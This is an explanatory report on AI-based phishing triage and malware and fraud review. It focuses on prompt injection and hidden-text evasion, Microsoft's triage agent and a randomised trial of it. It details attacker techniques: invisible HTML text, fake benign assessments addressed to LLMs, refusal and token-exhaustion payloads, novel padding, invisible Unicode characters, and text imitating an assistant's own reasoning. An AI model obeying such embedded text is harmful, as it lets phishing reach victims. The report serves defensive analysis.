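# AI systems that read content written by their adversaries: phishing triage, malware analysis, fraud review and moderation

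## What these systems do and why their input is different

Email providers, companies and online platforms use AI systems to read material that attackers may have written and to decide what happens to it. Many of the newer systems run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text, answers in text and can take instructions in plain language from its operator. Phishing messages and websites impersonate a bank, an employer or a software company to obtain passwords or money. Phishing triage is a first sorting of suspected phishing into items that need action and items that can be closed. Malware analysis examines a suspect program, either without running it (static analysis) or by running it in an isolated environment and recording what it does (dynamic analysis). A decompiler turns the program's machine code into something close to the source code a programmer would write, which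 an LLM can then explain. Fraud review looks for deception in payments, accounts and conversations, such as a series of messages in which a stranger persuades someone to transfer money. Moderation compares posts with a platform's rules.

Each job ends in a verdict, such as malicious or benign, that triggers an action. The email goes to the inbox or to quarantine, the payment clears or is held, and the post stays up or comes down.

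### One email, from report to action

Microsoft sells a phishing triage agent, a program that uses an LLM and carries out a series of steps by itself. When an employee uses Outlook to report an email as suspicious, the report raises an alert in Defender, Microsoft's security product, which starts the agent. The agent assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident so that human analysts can see who is handling it. Microsoft says an LLM then classifies the message as phishing or normal mail. The agent adds information about known threats and writes an explanation of its verdict. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent resolves the alert if it finds a false alarm and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it finds the email malicious.

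The agent has permission to read email content and manage alerts, so the most consequential thing it does alone is close a case. If it closes one by mistake, an analyst may never see the email.

Most reported emails are harmless and should be closed. Microsoft puts the harmless share at nine in ten or more, mostly bulk mail and ordinary spam, though it has a commercial reason to stress the labour its agent saves. The usefulness of a verdict depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all incoming items that are harmful. Suppose 10,000 reported emails arrive and 1,000 are phishing, a base rate of 10%. The system labels 900 of these as phishing, so its recall, the share of harmful items that it labels harmful, is 90%. The 100 it missed are false negatives. It also labels 450 of the 9,000 harmless emails as phishing, and these are false positives. Its precision, the share of items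 labelled harmful that really are harmful, is then 900 out of 1,350, or 67%.

| Situation (10,000 emails) | Phishing emails | Caught | Harmless emails flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 90% | 67% |
| Base rate 1%, same system | 100 | 90 | 495 | 90% | 15% |
| Base rate 10%, new disguise hides half of what the system used to catch | 1,000 | 450 | 450 | 45% | 50% |

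With a base rate of 1%, the same system sends analysts more than five harmless emails for every phishing email. Accuracy would hide the difference, because at a base rate of 10% a program that called every email harmless would be right 90% of the time and catch no phishing. In the last row, the system is unchanged, but the attackers have changed their emails and recall has halved. A recall figure therefore holds only for attackers who behave like those whose emails were used in the test.

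### Prompt injection

Attackers can disguise an item from any kind of detector, but against an LLM they can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in the material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks an LLM to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The program joins the recruiter's request and the CV into one text, the prompt, and the model may act on the candidate's sentence as if the recruiter had written it. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker writes something the system will later read, rather than typing into the system directly.

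The comparison with SQL injection in the post's title helps explain why the weakness is hard to remove. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a web form, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending their own command and the user's entry separately, so that the database never executes the entry. An LLM has no such separation. It receives a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can mark the untrusted text or train the model to give their own instructions priority, and both measures make an attack less likely to succeed. David C nevertheless doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection the way programmers eliminated SQL injection, and advises organisations to limit the damage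 it can do. Google's security staff hold a similar view. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem is not one that can be solved once and then left alone.

How often a system meets prompt injections depends on its job. An ordinary assistant that browses the web for its user seldom does. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about 1.2 billion crawled web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, roughly eight per million. The true number must be higher, because the search relied on a list of 3,963 known phrasings. But many of the injections were defensive, written by site owners to forbid the reuse of their content or to detect bots. A similar Google scan of the public web found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and experiments by individual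 site owners, though the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

A triage system receives items that a person or a filter already suspected, so any of them may be hostile, even if nine in ten turn out to be harmless. When a user asks an assistant to summarise a page, the task does not depend on the honesty of the page's author, and an attacker has to divert the assistant to a different task. A triage system's task is to judge the author, so a hostile author only has to change that judgement, and one different word in the system's answer is enough. An assistant can also skip a dubious page with little loss, but a triage system has to read dubious items because assessing them is its job.

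### What the attacker wants

Three outcomes serve the attacker: a wrong verdict, no verdict at all, and control of the reader's tools.

*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026), a study by the Japanese company NTT of phishing-site detectors, describes two ways an attacker can try to make a model misjudge a page. The attacker can add a false cover story, such as a claim that the page belongs to a university's security training, or try to give the model another role, such as that of a distracted user who knows little about computers. The cover story need not contain an instruction, so a model that ignored every instruction in the page could still count the story as evidence.

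The attacker can also try to stop the system from reaching any verdict. Koide and colleagues list text that provokes a refusal, in which the model's safety training or a filter reacts to the input and the model declines to continue. Other text asks for the answer in a format that the next program can't process, or sets the model an endless task that uses up its token budget. The benefit to the attacker depends on how the system was set up to handle items without a verdict. If a mail system delivers them, a refusal helps the attacker as much as a benign label. If it holds them for human review, the attacker can send enough of them to overwhelm the staff.

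An attacker's control over the model's tools matters most when the model can do more than label content. *In the Wild* (2025), a report from the security vendor Check Point's research arm, describes set-ups in which an LLM works inside a malware-analysis program, sometimes with authority to run commands on the analyst's computer. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. He recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between two developers, which is that a model processing text should have only the privileges of the party that supplied it. Applied strictly, the rule would leave a model that reads strangers' email with almost no power to act. Microsoft's agent has somewhat more power, since it can resolve alerts.

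### What a person sees and what a model reads

A phishing page must deceive its human visitor, as Koide and colleagues point out, so an attacker cannot openly add a paragraph addressed to a machine without giving the page away. But the attacker can place text where a detector will read it and a visitor probably won't, because the two read the page differently, which Koide and colleagues call perceptual asymmetry. A browser does not display programmers' comments, descriptive metadata or elements that the code marks as hidden, while a detector that takes in the source code gets all of it. People also overlook text in the visible part of the page, such as text that is tiny or almost the colour of its background, words in an image that appear nowhere in the source, and phrases in the web address. On the open web, about 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were in parts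 of the page that a browser never displays. Programs have even more space for hidden text, because the people who run them do not see the code at all. In June 2025, someone uploaded a piece of malware to a public scanning service that contained a passage addressed to an AI analyst, which Check Point Research then described.

Content can also be visible to a person but not to the machine. Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free mail filter POPFile, collected spammers' tricks in *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003). Some spam consisted of a picture with no text, and some had sentences cut into vertical strips that lined up only on the screen. Other senders wrote white words on a white background, or put the advertisement in the formatted version of a message and a passage about farm tenancies in the plain-text version. His advice on hidden text was "If the user can't see it neither should the Bayes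 engine", the statistical part of the filter. He expected that, to follow this advice, filters would probably need to render each message as a mail program does before reading it. But hidden text is also a clue. He noted that a filter can recognise a spammer's mail if the same words are hidden in every message.

### Evasion before language models

The filters in question were mostly of the kind called naive Bayes. Such a filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail and adds up the evidence:

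score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter adds up the scores of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A word that is more common in legitimate mail than in spam has a negative score, which lowers the total regardless of the word's position or meaning in the message. A spammer can therefore try to offset "mortgage" by adding a handful of such words.

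Spammers' early attempts to evade filters worked badly. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam, although senders were adding dictionary words and chunks of books and news stories. He explained that random words are about as likely to occur in spam as elsewhere, and that deliberate misspellings backfire because nobody else uses them. Only rewriting the message in less spam-like language seemed likely to succeed, and Graham thought spammers' software could not do that because it "would take AI".

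Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that learning algorithms usually assume the data do not depend on the classifier. This assumption fails in spam, intrusion and fraud detection, because people change their behaviour once a classifier starts to catch them. The paper models detection as a game in which the adversary can turn a malicious item x into an altered item x′ at a cost W(x, x′), and gains ΔU if the altered item passes as innocent. A rational adversary finds the lowest-cost alteration that gets past the threshold, and makes it only if W(x, x′) < ΔU. A classifier that can predict this alteration can allow for it, and in experiments on spam such a classifier sometimes did far better than an ordinary one. The solution requires each side to know the other's costs, which the researchers concede is unlikely in practice. The paper's account of the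 adversary's incentive does not depend on that knowledge, and it implies that a defence can succeed by making the cost of disguise exceed the gain, even where disguise remains possible.

Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and gave efficient methods for learning just enough about one to evade it. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they trained two kinds of filter on about half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users, then calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already adding them. Words common in news stories or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and with the best list for each filter, fewer than 150 were enough. An attacker who could send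 test messages and see which ones got through needed only 30. The filter that made fewer errors on ordinary mail was not necessarily harder to fool, because it gave some innocent words much larger negative weights than the other filter did. Frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests.

Retraining carries its own risk because the added words also enter the training data. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) recounts two tests in which adding common words to spam cut a filter's precision, from 84% to 67% in one and from 94% to 84% in the other. The filter had come to associate ordinary words with spam, so it flagged more legitimate mail.

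Fourteen years after the good-word experiments, the same weakness turned up in Cylance's commercial antivirus scanner, which used a neural network instead of a list of known threats. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Skylight Cyber, a small security firm, reverse-engineered the scanner. It converted each file into about 7,000 numerical features and computed a score from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (benign). Many of the features depended on pieces of text inside the file, and text from one popular video game pushed the score strongly towards benign. When Skylight Cyber added text from the game to the end of a password-stealing tool, the tool's score rose from −852 to 999, although its malicious code ran exactly as before.

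Skylight Cyber reported that the trick worked on close to 90% of 384 malware samples. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, gives a reported rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% from Cylance's own tests. Skylight Cyber, which found the flaw, stood to gain from a high figure and Cylance from a low one, but even at 50% an unskilled attacker could expect to succeed within a few tries. Cylance removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, added checks against tampering and said it had fully fixed the flaw. In September 2019, about seven weeks after the patch, Skylight Cyber wrote that the trick still worked on the home edition. CERT/CC expected no easy solution because the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough to work with. It advised developers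 to keep older methods, such as signatures and fixed rules, alongside machine learning.

### What language models added

An LLM responds to what a text means as well as which words it contains. Detectors like those Koide and colleagues study combine a page's address, source code and screenshot to work out what the page is for and which brand it imitates, so they can recognise phishing sites that resemble nothing in a reference list, including sites in other languages. Pasting a news story below a false login form does not change what information the form collects, so the kind of padding used in 2003 should be less effective.

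However, attackers can now give instructions to the system that reads their content. A spam filter or Cylance's network produced a number, and text added to an item could only raise or lower it. Attackers had to guess, send test messages or reverse-engineer the product to find out which text would work. With an LLM, they can use an ordinary sentence to tell it to take another role, answer in another format or use a tool. Koide and colleagues note that such sentences are short, easy to deploy and reusable across sites. Check Point Research compares this situation to the arrival of sandboxes, the isolated environments used for dynamic analysis. Malware authors responded to sandboxes with hundreds of evasion techniques, and the company, which sells defences against such attacks, expects hundreds more aimed at AI-based analysis.

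## Microsoft's phishing triage agent and its randomised trial

Microsoft introduced its phishing triage agent in March 2025 and made it generally available that November, as Pinkston announced in *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (2025). Microsoft says the agent examines the text of a reported email and screenshots of the message and its links, and opens links and attachments in an isolated environment. It also checks Microsoft's records of known threats and searches the organisation's other security data for related activity. A phisher writes the email and designs the linked page, but has much less influence over what the isolated environment records when the agent opens an attachment.

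### Permissions and lessons

The agent works under its own identity in the organisation's directory, with five permissions. Four let it read basic security data, Microsoft's AI security service, and the metadata and content of reported emails. The fifth lets it manage alerts so that it can classify and resolve them. None lets it send mail, delete mail or block a user. An administrator can instead connect the agent to an existing user account, but it then inherits all of that account's permissions, so Microsoft recommends a dedicated account with minimal permissions. Analysts can filter the queue for the agent's cases, inspect them after they are closed, and change a verdict. Defender displays the agent's steps as a decision tree, and an audit log records them.

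An analyst who changes a verdict can explain why in ordinary language. By default, the explanation only goes into an audit record. If the analyst chooses to teach the agent, it rewrites the explanation as a lesson and shows a preview. The software checks that the lesson is relevant and does not contradict earlier feedback. Once the analyst saves the lesson, the agent keeps it in memory and treats it as supporting evidence when a similar email arrives. Only a security administrator can withdraw the lesson.

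One of Microsoft's examples of good feedback is the rule that any email claiming to come from a benefits provider must use a particular company domain. Its examples of bad feedback include the rule that an email with a positive-sounding subject line is legitimate. Microsoft warns against such rules because they are subjective. A phisher could also easily write a positive-sounding subject line.

A reported email cannot create a lesson by itself, because every lesson starts with an analyst's correction. But analysts mostly look at emails that the agent has called malicious, so the mistakes they find are harmless emails it flagged. Lessons from these corrections will probably lead the agent to close more cases. Few corrections will counter this, because hardly anyone sees the phishing emails that the agent closed by mistake.

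### Protection against injected text

In May 2026, Microsoft's two documentation pages for the agent did not mention prompt injection. The safeguards they listed were minimal permissions, logging and a check of each action against the organisation's policies. These limit the damage a hijacked agent could do, but they do little against an attacker who only wants the agent to classify a phishing email as benign, because closing alerts is one of the agent's normal functions.

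The omission does not prove that the agent is unprotected. Microsoft describes classifiers that detect and block injected instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, and it may use something similar for the triage agent. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, also announces a newer filter that looks for prompt injections in emails before they reach a mailbox, classes those messages as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them. A preview began in July 2026, and Microsoft later moved the general release from early September to early October. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the filter runs alongside the existing checks and needs no configuration. It is on by default for customers with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2, which the triage agent also requires, so organisations that use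 the agent should have the filter too.

An injection should therefore reach the agent only if the filter missed it. Microsoft (2025) named data theft as one of the most widely demonstrated effects of indirect prompt injection. The company says the filter identifies attacks that try to steal data, discover an assistant's tools or expose its hidden instructions. An email that only gives the agent a reason to think it is harmless does none of these things, and phishers have already sent emails with text written for AI filters.

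### How the trial worked

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports an experiment with 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, Bono's employer. He started with 93 emails chosen at random from those that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono introduced errors to study. He changed the agent's verdict on ten malicious emails to harmless and replaced each explanation with one that fitted a similar harmless email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 received the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He created five false positives in the same way.

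Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had judged 23 of them correctly, 19 as harmless and 4 as malicious. The other two were a planted false negative and a planted false positive. This makes the agent's precision and recall both 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples.

Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
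- The aware group (56 people) saw the agent's verdict and explanation for each email, and the five emails it called malicious came first. Bono told them that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct.
- The blind group (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without the verdicts and explanations or any mention of AI.

All three groups had screenshots, the text of each email, a list of its links and cleaned attachments. Participants could not go back and change an answer. Those who made an honest effort earned between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. Correctly identifying a malicious email was worth four points, and correctly identifying a harmless one was worth one point.

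In the product, the agent automatically closes emails it judges benign, so analysts do not review them. Bono calls this rule "resolve-benign". In the trial, the aware group judged all 25 emails so that he could calculate results with and without the rule. To simulate the rule, he combined the analysts' answers on the five flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the other 20.

### Where the gain comes from

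Bono's main measure is the number of phishing emails correctly identified (true positives) per minute of analyst time. With the agent and automatic closing, analysts found 6.5 times as many per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that the agent is always right, as it was on the 93 emails, and that about 12% of reported emails are phishing, as in that sample. Bono also calculated the gain for a less accurate agent and for a higher share of phishing.

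| Agent's precision and recall | Phishing among reported emails | True positives per minute, relative to control | Part of the gain from automatic closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 80% | 12% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 100% | 20% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 80% | 20% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The agent's perfect score on 11 phishing emails is weak evidence of perfect recall. An agent that recognises 80% of phishing would get all 11 right about 9% of the time. Given Microsoft's larger samples, the most realistic figure is probably 5.0, which combines 80% accuracy with the observed share of phishing. Bono expected the agent to improve after the trial.

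To find the source of the gain, Bono applied automatic closing to the answers of the blind group, who had no verdicts or explanations. About four-fifths of the gain remained, so most of the improvement comes from emails that analysts no longer read. When 12% of reports are phishing, there are more than seven harmless emails for every malicious one, and the control group had to read them all.

Bono calculates the rate for analysts who use the agent as follows:

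true positives per minute = (π × α) / (average minutes per flagged email)

Here π is the agent's precision, and α is the share of correctly flagged phishing emails that the analysts confirm. The formula leaves out the agent's recall, so it has no penalty for phishing emails that the agent closes. With the same precision and reading time, an agent that flagged one phishing email in ten would score as well as one that flagged nine in ten.

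Bono compares recall separately. The control group caught 79% of the phishing emails. With automatic closing, analysts and agent together caught 88% if the agent was perfect and 70% if its precision and recall were 80%. After he adjusted for differences in the analysts' experience, the gap between 70% and 79% shrank to 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.497). He concludes that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. The data do not support so firm a conclusion, because they are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 8, a wider range than the 3 points either way that Bono had suggested as an example of an acceptable band.

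Microsoft's announcements do not mention that the agent's 6.5-fold gain was measured per minute. Pinkston wrote that the agent identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts. Microsoft (2026) repeated the figure for malicious emails and attributed it to "independent" studies, although Bono works for the company. Analysts with a perfect agent found only about a tenth more phishing than the control group in the same set of emails.

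Microsoft also advertises verdicts that are 77% more accurate. This figure is the rise in F1 score from 0.53 to 0.93, where F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Most of the rise comes from precision. The control group's precision was only 42%, because its members labelled many harmless emails as phishing. Analysts with a perfect agent could not make this mistake, because every email the agent passed to them was phishing. With an 80% agent, F1 rose by 48%.

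### Phishing among the closed emails

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails and 118 are phishing, about the same share as in Bono's sample. An agent with 80% precision and recall flags 118 emails, of which 94 are phishing and 24 are harmless. It closes the other 882 without an analyst seeing them, and about 24 of those, or one in 37, are phishing.

The planted false negatives suggest how many of the 24 an analyst would catch. Each analyst in the trial judged one such email. In the aware group, 46% (about 26 of 56) accepted the agent's wrong verdict, while 17% of the control group (about 9 of 52) judged the email harmless. The groups are small, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.001).

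The table applies these rates to the 882 closed emails. The hours are estimates based on Bono's average times per email. He labels these times as seconds, but they match his totals only if they are minutes.

| Who reads the 882 closed emails | Phishing missed | Phishing recovered | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 11 | 13 | 120 | 27 hours |
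| Analysts who do not see it | 4 | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

Seeing a benign verdict made analysts more likely to call an email harmless, whether or not it was. The aware group wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly, compared with 35% in the control group. In the example, a team that sees the verdicts misses seven more phishing emails and raises 180 fewer false alarms.

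Some of this deference was reasonable. If p is the probability that an email is malicious, an analyst earns more points on average by flagging it when 4p > 1 − p, or when p is above 20%. Bono had correctly told the aware group that only 5% of benign verdicts were wrong, so an analyst without strong evidence against a benign verdict would do best to accept it.

Bono found no comparable deference to malicious verdicts. The aware group accepted 54% of the planted false positives, and the control group made the same mistake on 48%. Chance could easily explain the difference. The aware group spent 53% longer than the control group on each malicious email, so he concludes that analysts investigated these emails instead of accepting the verdict without checking it.

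The order of the emails may partly explain why analysts deferred to benign verdicts. The aware group saw the planted false negative among 19 harmless emails, after finishing the flagged ones, while the control group could see it at any point. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without verdicts, so its results could have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts. Bono does not report how the blind group did on the planted errors.

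### The case for automatic closing

Bono argues that analysts should not review benign verdicts, because the review takes a lot of time and they would mostly agree with the agent. The argument about time is strong, since analysts in the example would spend about two hours for each phishing email they recovered, whether or not they saw the verdict. Real reviews may take longer. The trial's analysts had the evidence laid out for them and needed just over two minutes per email, whereas Microsoft says manual triage can take up to 30 minutes per alert.

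The time saved on the whole workload is also large. An unaided team would catch about 93 of the 118 phishing emails in about 39 hours. With an 80% agent and automatic closing, analysts would confirm about 83 in about seven hours. Bono's adjustment for experience would narrow the difference in emails caught.

Without the agent, an organisation might not review reported emails at all. Defender has a built-in rule that automatically resolves alerts about them, and customers have to switch it off before the agent can work. Bono suggests organisations may have found too few threats per hour of work to justify the staff.

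The agent's speed also matters because phishing campaigns can be short. Antipov (2026), in *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит*, a Russian trade-press article, relays Microsoft's example of a campaign called EvilTokens, which had 3,000 targets and took 85 minutes. A comparable operation a year earlier had 10 targets and lasted about 14 days. The agent usually triages an alert within 15 minutes, according to Cloud Wars, a technology news site.

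Bono's other argument, that analysts would agree with the agent anyway, is weaker. Even analysts who saw the wrong verdict caught 54% of the planted false negatives. The deference he measured is also a reason to hide the verdict from a second reader, who would then catch more. Pinkston describes a related Microsoft system that still uses human reviewers, alongside LLMs and older machine-learning models, to grade emails that customers submit for analysis.

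The trial also did not include emails designed to fool the agent. Bono created the errors by changing correct verdicts, so they did not reflect any weakness of the agent. An attacker who finds a message that the agent closes can send it repeatedly. Suppose that 50 of the 118 phishing emails come from one such campaign and the agent closes them all, while it still recognises 80% of the rest. It would then close about 64 phishing emails instead of 24, and its recall would fall to 46%. Analysts who reviewed only the flagged emails would see a shorter queue but little other sign of the missed emails.

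The agent's explanations might not reveal the mistake. In one that Bono reproduces, the agent classified an email as harmless, citing the sender's domain, the branding, the unsubscribe options and the resemblance to ordinary marketing, all of which a sender can choose. It also noted that the sender had never written before and that the domain had no known reputation, but treated these facts alone as insufficient to make the email malicious. A phisher who adds such signs of legitimacy, or a cover story like those Koide and colleagues describe, gives the agent material for a plausible but wrong explanation.

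A human reader is most useful against this kind of attack. Text that only a machine can see should not mislead someone who looks at the email as its recipient would, unless they have first read the agent's explanation. Bono's case for automatic closing is therefore reasonable when attackers ignore the agent. When they write to deceive it, the agent could close many more phishing emails than his figures imply, and an organisation can find out only by checking some of the closed emails.

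### Identity and cloud alerts

In March 2026 Microsoft announced that the agent would also triage alerts about user accounts and cloud systems, under the name Security Alert Triage Agent. Microsoft listed three account alerts in the preview version, two of which concern password spraying, in which an attacker tries common passwords on many accounts. It listed more than fifty cloud alerts, including those for cryptocurrency mining and software that gives an intruder remote control of a machine. The agent closes apparent false alarms by itself, as it does with email. For account and cloud alerts, it does not need permission to read email and cannot yet learn from analysts' feedback.

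Attackers write some of this evidence, though less than they write of a phishing email. An alert about a suspicious command may contain the command that the intruder typed. Wrongly closing an alert can also do more harm, because an alert about remote control may be the only sign that an intruder is inside the system, whereas at least one employee has already become suspicious of a reported email. Bono tested the agent only on email, so his figures for productivity and error do not carry over to these alerts.

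Microsoft has since made the agent part of Perception, a platform that coordinates several security agents and became generally available in November 2026 with four agents for defensive work, as Kovacs reported in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (2026). According to Antipov, Microsoft estimates from about 8 million signals that the triage agent can process around 80% of Defender alerts, though Microsoft does not promise every customer this result and people still make the critical decisions. Microsoft also reports that the agent saves analysts at one customer, St. Luke's University Health Network, more than 200 hours a month. Neither figure measures how often the agent judges alerts correctly or how many real attacks it closed as false alarms.

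## Phishing emails with text written for AI filters

Phishers were writing text for AI filters before Microsoft put its triage agent on general sale in November 2025. In October 2024, Sublime Security, which sells email protection, covered extortion emails with "LLM Manipulation Tactics" in its *Attack spotlight* series. Two more emails became public in August and September 2025, and several security companies have published samples since.

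### A password warning and a false invoice

*Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes an email that warned Gmail users of an expiring password and led them to a false login page. An email can carry two versions of the same message, one in plain text and one in HTML. Mail programs normally display only the HTML version, but a filter that reads the whole file gets both. The phisher used the plain-text version, as some spammers had in 2003, but filled it with instructions for an AI to reason in many layers and generate at least ten perspectives. A model that followed them might have used up its time or tokens before reaching a verdict.

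The researcher who found the email considered it serious evidence that attackers were experimenting, but was not certain of the phisher's intent. The text could also have been noise to confuse scanners, or a false flag. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* reports that the email reached the inbox, and attributes this to how it was sent. It came through SendGrid, a legitimate bulk-mail service, and passed two of the three standard checks on a sender's identity. Its link went first to a Microsoft address, and a CAPTCHA then kept automated scanners away from the phishing page. These measures work against filters with or without AI, so the email's delivery does not show that the hidden text had any effect.

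The September email claimed to contain an invoice from Booking.com. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports an analysis by StrongestLayer, another email security company. The HTML version included text that mail programs did not display. Some of it was irrelevant remarks in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that try to identify an email's language. The rest told any LLM to classify the message as benign and supplied a finished assessment, which called the email a routine notice from a business partner and rated its risk as low. The assessment was a cover story like those Koide and colleagues describe.

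The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, then downloaded a second file that also contained text for LLMs. A filter that opened the attachment in an isolated environment could have recorded this behaviour whatever the email said. SC Media writes that the attackers used prompt injections to bypass AI scanners, but does not identify any scanner that the email got past.

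### Where phishers put the text

Talos, Cisco's security research group, monitored hidden text in emails from March 2024 to July 2025. Phishers put it mostly in the body of the email, but sometimes in attachments or in the preview text that an inbox shows beside the subject. They hid it with ordinary HTML styling, which can shrink letters to nothing, match their color to the background, make them transparent or put them in a box with no width. *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), a report by Barracuda, which sells email filters, describes emails that combine several of these methods so that the text stays hidden if one fails.

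When a filter gives the model an email's raw source code, the model receives both the hidden text and the styling that hides it, so it could work out that nobody would see the text. According to Barracuda, LLMs often fail to do so unless trained or instructed to ignore hidden content.

### Newsletters and novels as padding

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime published two phishing emails that contained no instructions for AI filters. One urged recipients to renew their cloud storage and included the terms of a real Adidas offer in zero-size text. The other posed as a health insurance announcement and included, in small text almost the colour of the background, a scene from an online romance novel in which colleagues discuss the wording of a guide.

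Bertiger and Wescott think the phisher copied the Adidas text because filters had let the original newsletter through. Lowd and Meek's good-word attack on spam filters used the same idea. Against an LLM, a long harmless passage can work by making a short lure seem incidental. This padding, like a cover story, can influence even a model that ignores every command in the email. Barracuda gives the example of a 20-word link inside an invisible 400-word story.

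Cisco Talos showed that hidden text can change how a model describes a phishing email. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the full source code of an email about an expiring password, and the model described the message as neutral and as a request for action. After they added a little hidden text, it called the message positive in one trial and an attempt to schedule a meeting in another. A filter that relied on these descriptions could have misjudged the email. But the researchers tested only one email on a weak model and did not run a complete filter.

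Sublime sees padding more often than any other text aimed at AI systems. Bertiger and Wescott say that the commands that make headlines, such as telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, account for less than 1% of the prompt injections they see. That figure depends on a broad definition of prompt injection. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion*, from a competing vendor, limits the term to text that a model is meant to read as an instruction, and classes other hidden text as scanner evasion, which is older than LLMs. Most of what Sublime counts as prompt injection would not meet that narrower definition.

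### Commands and false context

Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe one of the rarer samples, which Sublime found in a campaign to steal passwords. The email offered a shared document. A passage far below the link, after a long blank space, imitated the data a browser might give its built-in AI assistant. It was written in the first person, as if the assistant were describing its own work, and included a statement that the assistant ignored embedded instructions.

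Scholten and Filar believe the phisher wanted the model to mistake the passage for its own reasoning and overlook the lure. They also suggest that the false browser data might have been a marker for tracking the email or for the phishing page to use. The passage breaks off mid-sentence, so the phisher may have copied part of a real assistant's instructions without knowing what effect they would have.

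Other phishers have targeted the recipient's own AI assistant. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime observed on 22 October 2026. The emails went mainly to financial controllers, appeared to come from the heads of their companies and contained invoices for about $88,000, with a 10% discount that would soon expire. They also contained an invisible instruction for AI agents that summarise email or act on it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda has also found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Such an email can succeed after a filter has let it through for unrelated reasons.

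### How common the emails are and whether they work

Wescott told IT Brew, a trade publication, that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of padding in one week. Barracuda counted more than a million padded emails between April and mid-July 2026, all from campaigns that promised shopping rewards or gift cards. The numbers are hard to compare because Wescott counted unique cases while Barracuda counted emails, and a single design can produce a million emails.

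Hidden text can also appear in a large number of emails without containing instructions to an AI. Microsoft searched its customers' email for invisible characters from a little-used part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. Researchers had shown that these characters can spell out a message that a model reads but a person cannot see. The search found about 21,000 emails with the characters on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million later that month, and the campaign that used the characters stopped doing so on a large scale in mid-May.

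Microsoft's researchers examined a sample of the emails and found offers of business loans, but no hidden instructions. The senders had inserted an invisible character into words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for the word would miss it. The character can also interfere with a machine-learning filter, because it changes how the software divides the word into tokens. Over 99% of the emails triggered checks that did not depend on the invisible characters, such as those on the sender's reputation and the links. On a day with two million emails, as many as 20,000 could pass those checks, though the search for invisible characters could catch them.

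Wescott said of padding, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine circumstances in which it would. Sublime's product caught both samples he and Bertiger published. They expect padding to change a verdict only if it is rich enough and the other signs of phishing are weak. The product could also detect the cloud-storage email by its imitation of a known brand, urgent language, suspicious links and unfamiliar sender.

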